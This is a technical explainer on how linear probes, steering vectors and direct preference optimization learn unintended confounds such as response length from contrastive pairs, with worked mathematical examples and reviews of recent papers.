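# Unintended Differences in Contrastive Pairs: What Probes, Steering Vectors and Preference Training Learn from Them

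## What is a contrastive pair, and how do probes, steering and preference training use one?

A contrastive pair is two examples, one that shows a concept such as politeness or honesty and one that lacks it, chosen so that a method can learn from the difference. Three common methods for studying and shaping large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, use such pairs. A linear probe detects a concept from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A steering vector changes those numbers while the model is writing, to push its output towards the concept. Preference training changes the model itself, making it more likely to write text like one example in the pair and less likely to write text like the other.

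Each method uses whatever differences there are between the two examples, intended or not. If the polite examples are also longer, a method can learn length as well as politeness, or instead of it.

Such a mistake can reach real products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) proposes using steering vectors to control behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) both document released models that were trained with direct preference optimization, a popular form of preference training.

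### One pair, many differences

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I return this jacket?" The chatbot could reply politely, "Thank you for getting in touch! Yes, you can return the jacket within 30 days, as long as you have the receipt. Please let me know if I can help." Or it could reply curtly, "Yes, 30 days. No receipt, no refund. Obviously." Someone who wants to capture politeness could use these two replies as a contrastive pair, but the replies also differ in other ways.

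| Property | Polite reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 words | 8 words |
| First word | "Thank" | "Yes" |
| Grammar | Full sentences | Fragments |
| Exclamation marks | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of "no" | 0 | 2 |
| Offer of further help | Yes | No |

Some of these differences, such as the thanks and the offer of help, are arguably part of being polite. Length is not, since a reply of any length can be polite or rude. The replies may also differ in ways that no reader could spot in a single pair. For example, one person might have written all the polite replies in a dataset and another all the curt ones.

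### Linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). To get activations for the jacket pair, a researcher runs the model on the question followed by the polite reply, then on the question followed by the curt reply, and saves the vectors from a chosen layer. A reply has many tokens, so the researcher must also decide which activations to use. Common choices are the last token's activation or the average over the whole reply.

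A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from an activation $x$. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $w$ is the vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and a higher score $s(x)$ means "more likely polite." The usual way to find $w$ and $b$ is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make this loss as small as possible on average over the training examples:

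$$-\big[\ell \log \sigma(s(x)) + (1-\ell)\log(1-\sigma(s(x)))\big]$$

The label $\ell$ is 1 for a polite reply and 0 for a curt one. The loss is small when the probe assigns a high probability to the correct label.

A simpler approach skips the fitting. The researcher averages the activations of all the polite replies, averages those of all the curt replies, and subtracts:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

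This is the difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) call a "mass-mean" probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. Its direction can differ from the one logistic regression finds. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which activations also vary along the direction of a second feature that is unrelated to the label but not at right angles to the concept's direction. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to reduce interference from that feature, while the difference of means still points from one average to the other.

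Probes appeal to developers as monitors because the model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a small calculation of its own. The developer sets a threshold and acts on any text that scores above it.

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen example with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Suppose a probe gives three polite replies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three curt replies scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to match a polite reply with a curt one, and the polite reply scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random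 scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that examples without the behaviour tend to score higher. A "politeness probe" that measured only length would get 1.0 on a test set where every polite reply was longer than every curt one, and 0 if every polite reply was shorter.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its output. Panickssery and colleagues build theirs by contrastive activation addition, or CAA. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions with an answer letter at the end. One question in this format, which Braun uses as an illustration, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of the question ends with the letter for the impatient choice and the other copy ends with the letter for the patient choice, so the two texts differ in a single token. The researcher records the activation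 at that letter in both copies, subtracts one from the other, and averages over many questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i^+ - a_i^-\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the activations from the two sides of pair $i$ at the chosen layer. The same formula works for free text like the jacket replies.

While the model generates a new answer, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the behaviour. With $\alpha = 1$, the shift would move the average curt activation onto the average polite one. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding the mean difference brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single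 vector. That distance includes every difference between the partners, whether or not it has to do with the intended behaviour.

Researchers also build steering vectors in several other ways. Activation addition, an earlier method, uses a single pair without averaging. Some methods take the direction along which the paired differences vary most, and others reuse the weights of a trained classifier. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that researchers often use "difference of means" loosely for all of these, so readers cannot tell from the name alone how someone built a vector.

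### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, works with the probabilities that a model assigns to whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the text before it. Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the model to minimise this loss:

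$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $r(y)$ compares the model in training with an earlier version of itself:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The other symbols are as follows:

- $x$ is the prompt, here the jacket question.
- $y_w$ is the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser").
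- $D$ is the dataset of such examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before DPO began.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference.
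- $\sigma$ is the same logistic function that logistic regression uses.

$r(y)$ is called the implicit reward of response $y$. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The bracket after $\sigma$ contains the difference between two implicit rewards, called the implicit reward margin. The loss falls as this margin grows.

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the polite reply and halves that of the curt one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5)$, or about 0.139, and the loss drops to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. These changes are larger when the implicit rewards rank the two in the wrong order. Because the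 loss contains no term for politeness, an update raises the probability of the whole polite reply, including its exclamation mark.

The form of this loss comes from an older procedure. Developers first train a separate reward model on human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. This procedure commonly assumes a person prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues show that the language model's probabilities can stand in for the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Since both responses answer the same prompt, that term cancels from $r_1 - r_2$.

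### True pairs and unpaired groups

DPO's derivation thus requires two responses to the same prompt. Probes and steering vectors don't require this, and researchers call quite different kinds of data "contrastive".

The strictest pairs differ in one word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) fills templates to produce sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad." In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the assistant's words are identical within a pair, and only the opening instruction to be honest or deceptive changes. Their data on high-stakes situations are also paired, but the wording is not matched. In one pair, a user asks for park ideas in one prompt and for help with a dam that might fail in the other. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use a "contrastive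 prompt pair" for formality that sets a request for a professional email on quarterly performance against a request to text a friend about the quarter. These prompts also differ in medium and audience.

Other datasets have no pairs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, compares 72 examples that contain a concept with 72 that do not. It samples the instructions for the two groups separately. GPT-4o mini writes the responses that contain the concept, and the model under study writes the others. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) subtracts the mean of 64 shared negative examples from the mean of 48 concept examples and equates the result with the contrast in CAA.

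The two kinds of data are easy to mix up because, as Braun notes, the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two averages. For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, and two polite replies have activations (3, 5) and (5, 7), while their curt partners have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The paired differences are (2, 4) and (4, 4), which average (3, 4). If the curt replies swap partners, the differences become (2, 2) and (4, 6), but the average is still (3, 4).

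The benefit of pairing therefore comes from how researchers choose the examples. If both sides answer the same questions, the subject matter contributes equally to both averages and largely drops out when one is subtracted from the other. Panickssery and colleagues rely on this when they write that their format cancels "other confounding variables." But subtraction can only cancel what the two sides have in common, so it would not remove the difference in length between the two jacket replies, even though they answer the same question.

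### Confounds, label noise and real preferences

A confound is a property other than the intended concept that differs systematically between the two sides. Many papers call it a spurious feature. For example, length is a confound when the polite replies are longer on average. If they are longer in some pairs and shorter in others, the differences tend to cancel out. For preference data, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) divides the features of a response into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. That correlation may disappear once people use the model.

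The way a dataset is built can introduce a confound. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), one part of Olmo 3's preference data has 125,000 pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a far smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The responses are meant to differ in quality, but in every pair they also differ in which model wrote them, and the larger model's response is always the chosen one.

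Label noise is a different problem, in which labels are wrong at random, for example because an annotator clicks on the wrong reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard model, in which each label flips with some fixed probability $\epsilon$. For a difference of means over pairs, these flips multiply the expected vector by $1 - 2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 10%, the expected vector shrinks to 80% of its length and keeps its direction. Corrections for label noise include a version of the DPO loss that subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels. They would not correct for length in the jacket example, where every label is correct and the polite reply is longer.

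Errors that depend on content are closer to a confound. If tired annotators pick the longer reply whenever they are unsure, their mistakes all favour longer replies and do not average out. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates random flips and feature-dependent flips as separate conditions. *DeDPO* (2026), which concerns image generators, makes a similar distinction for preference labels from an AI annotator and describes their departures from human judgement as systematic bias.

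Annotators may also actually want longer replies. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for them. A model that learns to write at length from such annotators has learned their actual preference, even if its developer thinks the preference is mistaken. The longer reply can win repeatedly in the training data whether or not annotators want length itself. A developer can tell the cases apart by showing annotators two equally polite replies that differ only in length. If they still choose the longer one, better-matched pairs will not remove the preference, and the developer has to decide whether to accept it or give different instructions.

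That decision can be conditional. In its work on school mathematics questions, *One Bias After Another* (2026) aims to prevent length alone from changing the reward when the correctness of the answer stays the same. It does not aim to remove the effect of length in every case.

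## Why is a confound learned along with the concept?

Probes, steering vectors and DPO learn confounds in different ways, so a dataset that is safe for one method can cause another to learn a confound. The difference of means is the easiest to understand because it involves only averaging and subtraction.

### Averaging keeps every systematic difference

Suppose an activation is a sum of separate contributions. Each property $k$ of a text, such as its politeness or its length, has an amount $f_k$ and its own direction $d_k$ among the activations:

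$$a = a_0 + \sum_k f_k d_k + \text{noise}$$

Real activations follow this picture only roughly, but any method that represents a concept as a direction relies on something like it. Averaging each side of the contrast and subtracting gives, apart from sampling noise:

$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = \bar\Delta_c\, d_c + \sum_{k \neq c} \bar\Delta_k\, d_k$$

Here $\bar\Delta_c$ is the average difference in the concept between the two sides, and each $\bar\Delta_k$ is the average difference in some other property. A property drops out only if its average is the same on both sides, so every confound contributes in proportion to its average difference.

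Collecting more pairs from the same source makes the estimated vector more precise but does not remove the confound. Suppose polite replies exceed curt ones by an average of 1 unit of politeness and 0.5 units of length, and individual pairs vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 pairs, the vector's component for reply length has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the expected value is still 0.5.

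### The direction of greatest variation can be the confound

Some steering methods use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the paired differences vary most, called the first principal component. PCA normally starts by subtracting the average difference, which the difference of means keeps.

Im and Li point out that if the concept shifts every pair by the same vector, the differences do not vary, so their first principal component is undefined. Now suppose length is a confound. The polite reply is always 1 unit more polite than its partner, but it is 2 units longer in half the pairs and 2 units shorter in the other half. The length differences average out, so the difference of means contains only politeness. PCA finds a variance of 0 for politeness and 4 for length, so its first component contains only length. PCA would still return length without first subtracting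 the mean difference, because the average squared difference is 1 for politeness and 4 for length.

Im and Li used PCA to find a vector for steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. The positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly at right angles to this vector. Steering with it gave 68% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, compared with 90% for the mean difference. Im and Li did not identify what the PCA vector represented, so the result doesn't show that PCA had picked up a confound.

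Marks and Tegmark saw a confound more directly, although they applied PCA to the activations themselves and not to paired differences. When they took activations from the last word of a statement instead of its closing punctuation, the leading components sometimes reflected that word. Statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

### A probe can use a confound it does not need

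Trained probes, like averages, can pick up a confound. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier can use a confound such as length even when politeness alone separates the two sides perfectly, so that using length can't improve accuracy.

Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example, and a max-margin classifier makes that distance as large as possible. Four invented replies show the problem:

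| Reply | Politeness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly polite, long | 1 | 1 |
| Very polite, short | 3 | −1 |
| Mildly curt, short | −1 | −1 |
| Very curt, long | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the politeness score classifies all four replies correctly. Length has the same average on both sides, so the difference of means gives it no weight. But a probe that uses only politeness puts the two mild replies at a distance of 1 from the boundary, while one that weights politeness and length equally puts all four at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The max-margin probe therefore gives length as much weight as politeness.

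The general proof works the same way. Kumar and colleagues start with the best classifier that uses only concept features and tilt it slightly towards the other features. The examples closest to the boundary move away from it, because their other features agree with the label. More distant examples may move closer, but a small enough tilt keeps them outside the original margin, so the margin always increases.

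The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The model's representation is frozen, and it splits cleanly into concept features and other features.
- The concept features alone can classify every training example correctly.
- The other features can correctly classify the examples closest to the boundary of the concept-only classifier.
- The representation is centred on zero, so the classifier needs no constant term.

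The argument depends most on the third assumption, which isn't about the dataset as a whole. In the table, length agrees with the label on only two of the four replies, but those two set the margin. A designer who checks only that the two sides have the same average length would miss this.

Most probes use logistic regression rather than a max-margin objective. But when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, logistic regression trained by gradient descent without a penalty on large weights tends towards the max-margin direction. Perfect separation is common when activations have many dimensions and datasets are small. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts in an image model, using 100 images for each, and every training set was perfectly separable. They also note that Adam, a widely used training algorithm,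 gives significantly different solutions from plain gradient descent. The proof therefore shows what can happen, but doesn't predict the weights of any particular probe.

Kumar and colleagues also tested real language models, without imposing their assumptions. In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never." They trained a classifier that did not rely on negation, then repeatedly trained a probe for negation and deleted the direction it found from the representation. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction except zero. It would not have fallen if the probes had found only negation. Enough rounds of deletion can destroy a representation whatever the probes find, so the difference between the correlated and uncorrelated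 data is better evidence than the drop in accuracy alone.

The experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggests that ordinary data contain plenty of usable confounds. They trained a probe for a concept, such as "horse," and collected images without horses that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to detect those false alarms, so none of its positive examples contained a horse. Across the 148 concepts, the second probes detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard ones. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Some of that similarity comes from the design, because the first probe's errors supplied the second's positive examples. Even so, features found in images without the concept were enough to detect it most of the time.

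### DPO as logistic regression on differences

DPO adjusts a whole network, which makes it harder to analyse. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study a simplified model called a log-linear policy. It describes each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, such as its accuracy and length, and gives each feature an adjustable weight. The probability of a response depends on the weighted total:

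$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y))$$

The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two responses. Write $\Delta\phi$ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features, and $\tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the change in the weights since training began. The implicit reward margin is then $\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi$, and the loss for one pair becomes:

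$$-\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)$$

This is logistic regression on feature differences, with every label equal to 1 and no constant term. Its gradient, averaged over pairs, is:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi))\,\Delta\phi\big]$$

At the start of training $\tilde\theta$ is zero, so the inner bracket equals ½ for every pair. The first DPO update therefore moves the weights along $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. This is a difference of means, and it includes any confounds.

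Later updates depart from it. While margins are small, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac z4$. Substituting this into the gradient gives:

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the average product of each pair of feature differences. Setting the gradient to zero gives the point where training settles, provided that $\Sigma$ has an inverse:

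$$\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The approximation is good for modest margins, with an error in $\sigma$ below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2.

The weights in this formula also bring the margins of all pairs as close as possible to 2, in average squared distance. Linearised DPO therefore rewards a feature both for raising margins that are below 2 and for lowering margins that are above 2.

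### Two routes into the weights

With one concept feature $c$ and one confound $s$, the formula gives the confound this weight:

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The two terms in the numerator correspond to the two routes that Moya and colleagues identify. They call the $\mu_s$ term mean bias. Chosen responses have more of the confound on average, so the confound gains weight. They call the $\mu_c$ term correlation leakage. It appears when the confound rises and falls with the concept across pairs, even if the confound's average difference is zero.

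Because of the minus sign, this term lowers the confound's weight when the confound and the concept rise together, although "leakage" could be read to mean that the confound gains some of the concept's weight. For example, if longer responses tend to have larger quality gaps in their favour, subtracting a little for length reduces the margins that are too large.

For example, let $\Sigma_{cc} = 2$, $\Sigma_{cs} = 0.5$ and $\Sigma_{ss} = 1$, and let the concept's mean difference be 1. The table shows three mean differences for the confound and omits the common factor $2/\beta$ from the DPO weights. The difference of means always gives the concept a weight of 1.

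| Confound's mean difference | DPO weight on concept | DPO weight on confound | Difference-of-means weight on confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.5 |

The difference of means ignores the confound only when the confound's mean difference is 0. DPO ignores it only when that difference is 0.25, the value predicted from the confound's association with the concept ($\Sigma_{cs}/\Sigma_{cc}$ times the concept's mean difference, or $0.5/2 \times 1$). Both methods would ignore the confound only if it had a mean difference of zero and no association with the concept, and no dataset in the table meets both conditions.

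The top row matters in practice when a developer notices that chosen responses are longer and rebalances the data until the average length difference is zero, but leaves length associated with quality. A steering vector built from the difference of means would then not encode length, but a model trained with DPO on the same data would learn to penalise longer responses.

Margins in this example average about 1, so the linear approximation is somewhat inaccurate and a full DPO fit would give different magnitudes. The signs are more reliable. If the feature differences follow a multivariate normal distribution, the exact optimum points in the same direction as the linearised one, so the zero in the middle row stays zero.

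Researchers face a similar choice when they build probes. When Marks and Tegmark expect new data to resemble the training data, they multiply the difference of means by an inverse covariance matrix, which gives a standard method called linear discriminant analysis. DPO's $\Sigma^{-1}$ plays the same role. This adjustment improves classification on similar data, but it can also give weight to a feature that the plain difference of means would leave out.

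### Do the two routes usually cancel?

Moya and colleagues' main theorem is that DPO "generically" gives a confound nonzero weight if the confound has a nonzero mean difference or a nonzero association with the concept. "Generically" means that the exceptions, such as the middle row of the table, require the two terms to cancel exactly, which would have probability zero if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ were picked at random.

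In preference data, however, annotators choose between the two items in each pair, and their choices make $\mu$ depend on $\Sigma$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such choices, cancellation is the normal outcome.

To see why, suppose an annotator compares responses A and B, shown in random order, whose features differ by $\delta = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$. A Bradley–Terry annotator picks A with probability $\sigma(u\cdot\delta)$, where $u$ contains the weight that the annotator places on each feature. The chosen-minus-rejected difference is $\delta$ if A wins and $-\delta$ if B wins. For a given pair, it therefore averages:

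$$(2\sigma(u\cdot\delta) - 1)\,\delta \approx \tfrac12\,(u\cdot\delta)\,\delta$$

Averaging over all pairs gives $\mu \approx \tfrac12\,\Sigma u$. Swapping A and B does not affect $\Sigma$, because two minus signs cancel in each product. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives:

$$\tilde\theta^\star \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\cdot\tfrac12\,\Sigma u = \frac{u}{\beta}$$

DPO recovers the annotator's weights, up to the factor $1/\beta$. If the annotator gives the confound no weight, neither does DPO, however strongly the confound correlates with the concept. In the example, an annotator with a weight of 1 on the concept and 0 on the confound produces mean differences of 1 and 0.25, as in the middle row. This result does not depend on the approximation, since ordinary logistic regression with unlimited data also recovers the weights that generated the labels, as long as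 the model includes all the relevant features and none duplicates the others.

Intuitively, longer responses win more often in such data because they tend to be better. Once the model accounts for quality, length adds no information about which response wins.

The cancellation fails in several realistic situations:

- **Annotators respond to the confound.** If they give length some weight of its own, DPO recovers that weight too.
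- **The model represents the concept poorly.** Removing the concept feature from the middle row raises the confound's weight from 0 to 0.25. Keeping the feature but adding random measurement error with a variance of 1 raises it to about 0.09. The confound gains weight because it carries information about the concept that the model cannot get elsewhere.
- **Nobody compared the responses.** In the Olmo 3 pairs, the chosen response always came from the larger model, so no annotator's judgement ties $\mu$ to $\Sigma$.
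- **The better response always wins.** If the features fully capture what makes a response better, some set of weights then ranks every training pair correctly. Logistic regression heads for a max-margin solution, and the result of Kumar and colleagues becomes relevant.
- **Training stops early.** The first update follows $\mu$, which includes the confound. If training in the middle row follows the linearised gradient in small steps, the confound's weight climbs to about an eighth of the concept's final weight before it falls back to zero.

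The most common of these reasons in language models is probably that the model represents the concept poorly. A model can easily compute a response's length, but it may lack the knowledge needed to tell whether the response is correct or helpful.

### What the paper's own experiments assume

Moya and colleagues assume that changing a confound while holding the concept fixed does not alter people's preferences. If annotators also follow the Bradley–Terry model and the concept features are fully represented, the confound's weight would be zero. They correctly state that their theory does not need the Bradley–Terry model, because the formula applies to any $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. But this also means that the assumption about preferences does not by itself lead to the theorem's conclusion. The assumption would also be violated in one of the paper's own examples of how confounds arise, in which annotators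 prefer longer responses of equal quality.

The experiments mostly fall under the exceptions above. In the main description of the linear experiments, labels depend on all the feature differences, including the confounds. In the neural network experiment, a hidden quality score determines which item is better. The concept features carry this score with noise of standard deviation 1, while the confound, a shortcut feature, has noise of standard deviation 0.15, so the confound is a more reliable guide to quality. In a small reward-learning experiment, the confound has the same value as one of the concept features for all five items, so the data cannot separate them.

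One experiment tests the case where cancellation should occur. Its annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and use only the five concept features, which are correlated with five confounds. Moya and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs for 15,000 steps and repeated this 30 times. The overall size of the confound weights rose above the predicted value, then fell slowly but remained above it. They attribute this to margins growing too large for the linear approximation. Cancellation could also explain it, since it would make a confound's weight rise early and then fall. If so, longer training would have reduced the weights further, until only the effect of sampling noise remained.

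### When the confound changes after training

A weight on a confound does no harm while the confound keeps predicting quality. Moya and colleagues therefore compare the training data $P$ with the data $Q$ that the model meets in use. If the concept's mean difference stays the same, the average margin changes by:

$$\beta\,\tilde\theta_s\cdot\big(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\big)$$

The harm depends on the confound's weight times the shift in its mean. In the bottom row of the table, the average margin during training is about 1.14. It falls to 0.86 if longer responses stop being better on average, and to 0.57 if the length difference reverses. The over-corrected model in the top row also starts at 1.14, but its margin falls to 0.86 when longer responses become the better ones. A confound can cause errors even when its mean difference drops to zero, because its weight still adds random variation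 to each comparison.

More training data from the same distribution cannot fix this. Moya and colleagues split the loss of performance under $Q$ into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift error, which does not. The shift error comes from the weights that unlimited data from $P$ would produce, so extra pairs from $P$ only bring the model closer to those weights. Their proposed remedy, tie training, changes the mix of pairs.

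They tested this on a synthetic hotel-booking task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. The better hotel depended on attributes such as price, distance and rating, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and renovation year closely tracked quality in the 5,000 training pairs. After DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar pairs. Its accuracy dropped to 74% when the irrelevant details no longer tracked quality, and to 64% when they pointed to the worse hotel. The labels always favoured the better hotel and the model had to work out quality from a written description, both of which are conditions under which a confound can gain weight. The drop therefore does not show that DPO would give weight to the confound with Bradley–Terry labels and a well-represented concept.

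A linear experiment with training sets of 200 to 50,000 pairs is harder to interpret. As the training set grew, accuracy rose slightly on familiar data and levelled off just below chance on data with the confounds reversed. That matches the predicted shift error. But in the settings listed for this run, the labels depend only on the concept features, so the confounds should have ended up with almost no weight. The run also capped the total size of the weights, which could leave some weight on the confounds, but a cap alone probably would not push accuracy below chance. The result would be easier to explain if the labels also depended on the confounds, as they do in the paper's general description of its linear data.

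## How much of what DPO learns is response length?

Researchers have studied length more closely than any other confound in preference training, partly because it is easy to measure. Models usually write longer answers after DPO, for three possible reasons. The chosen responses in the data may be longer, the DPO loss adds up a term for every token, and the people or models that judge responses tend to favour long ones.

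### Where the extra length comes from

The length gap in human-labelled data can be small. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the gap for two standard datasets. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, preferred replies average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2.

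Synthetic data can have much larger length gaps. Before filtering, the chosen response was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs in *Olmo 3*, and more than 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs written by a large and a small Qwen model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the larger model's response is longer in 81% of pairs from the same two models.

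The second source is the loss itself. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

$$r(y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this sum distorts the reward whenever the two responses differ in length.

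For example, if each word in the jacket replies counts as one token, the polite reply has 30 tokens and the curt one has 8. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.03 on average and that of each rejected token by 0.01. If the polite reply is the chosen one, the margin before multiplying by $\beta$ is $30 \times 0.03 - 8 \times 0.01 = 0.82$. If the curt reply is the chosen one, the margin is $8 \times 0.03 - 30 \times 0.01 = -0.06$, so the loss treats the pair as wrongly ranked even though the chosen tokens gained more on average.

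A long chosen response can lower a pair's reward margin as well as inflate it. If training has lowered the probability of both responses, by 0.01 per chosen token and 0.03 per rejected token, the two margins swap and the pair with the long chosen response gets −0.06. A large margin also reduces a pair's weight in the DPO gradient. Lu and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they conclude that pairs with a long chosen response get inflated rewards and so contribute more to training. Length does increase the number of tokens that an update pushes up or down. Long chosen responses and long rejected ones push in opposite directions, so their combined effect probably matters most when the data already contain more long chosen responses.

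Judges are the third source. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 identified people. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it won about 73% of the time, although the longer response may sometimes have been better. Model judges can have a similar effect. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on preferences from GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on pairs that always favoured the larger model's response.

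### From RLHF to DPO

Researchers first studied the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that uses a separate reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) grouped outputs into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band before and after training. On long-form web questions, only 2% of the reward gain came from better scores at the same length. The share was 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

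They then replaced the reward model with a score based only on length. Models trained on this score beat the starting model in 56%, 64% and 59% of simulated comparisons on the three tasks, compared with 58%, 63% and 58% for models trained on the learned reward. The judges' bias toward longer answers may explain part of these results, but probably not all. On the web questions, picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave longer answers than training on length did, but these answers won only 48% of comparisons.

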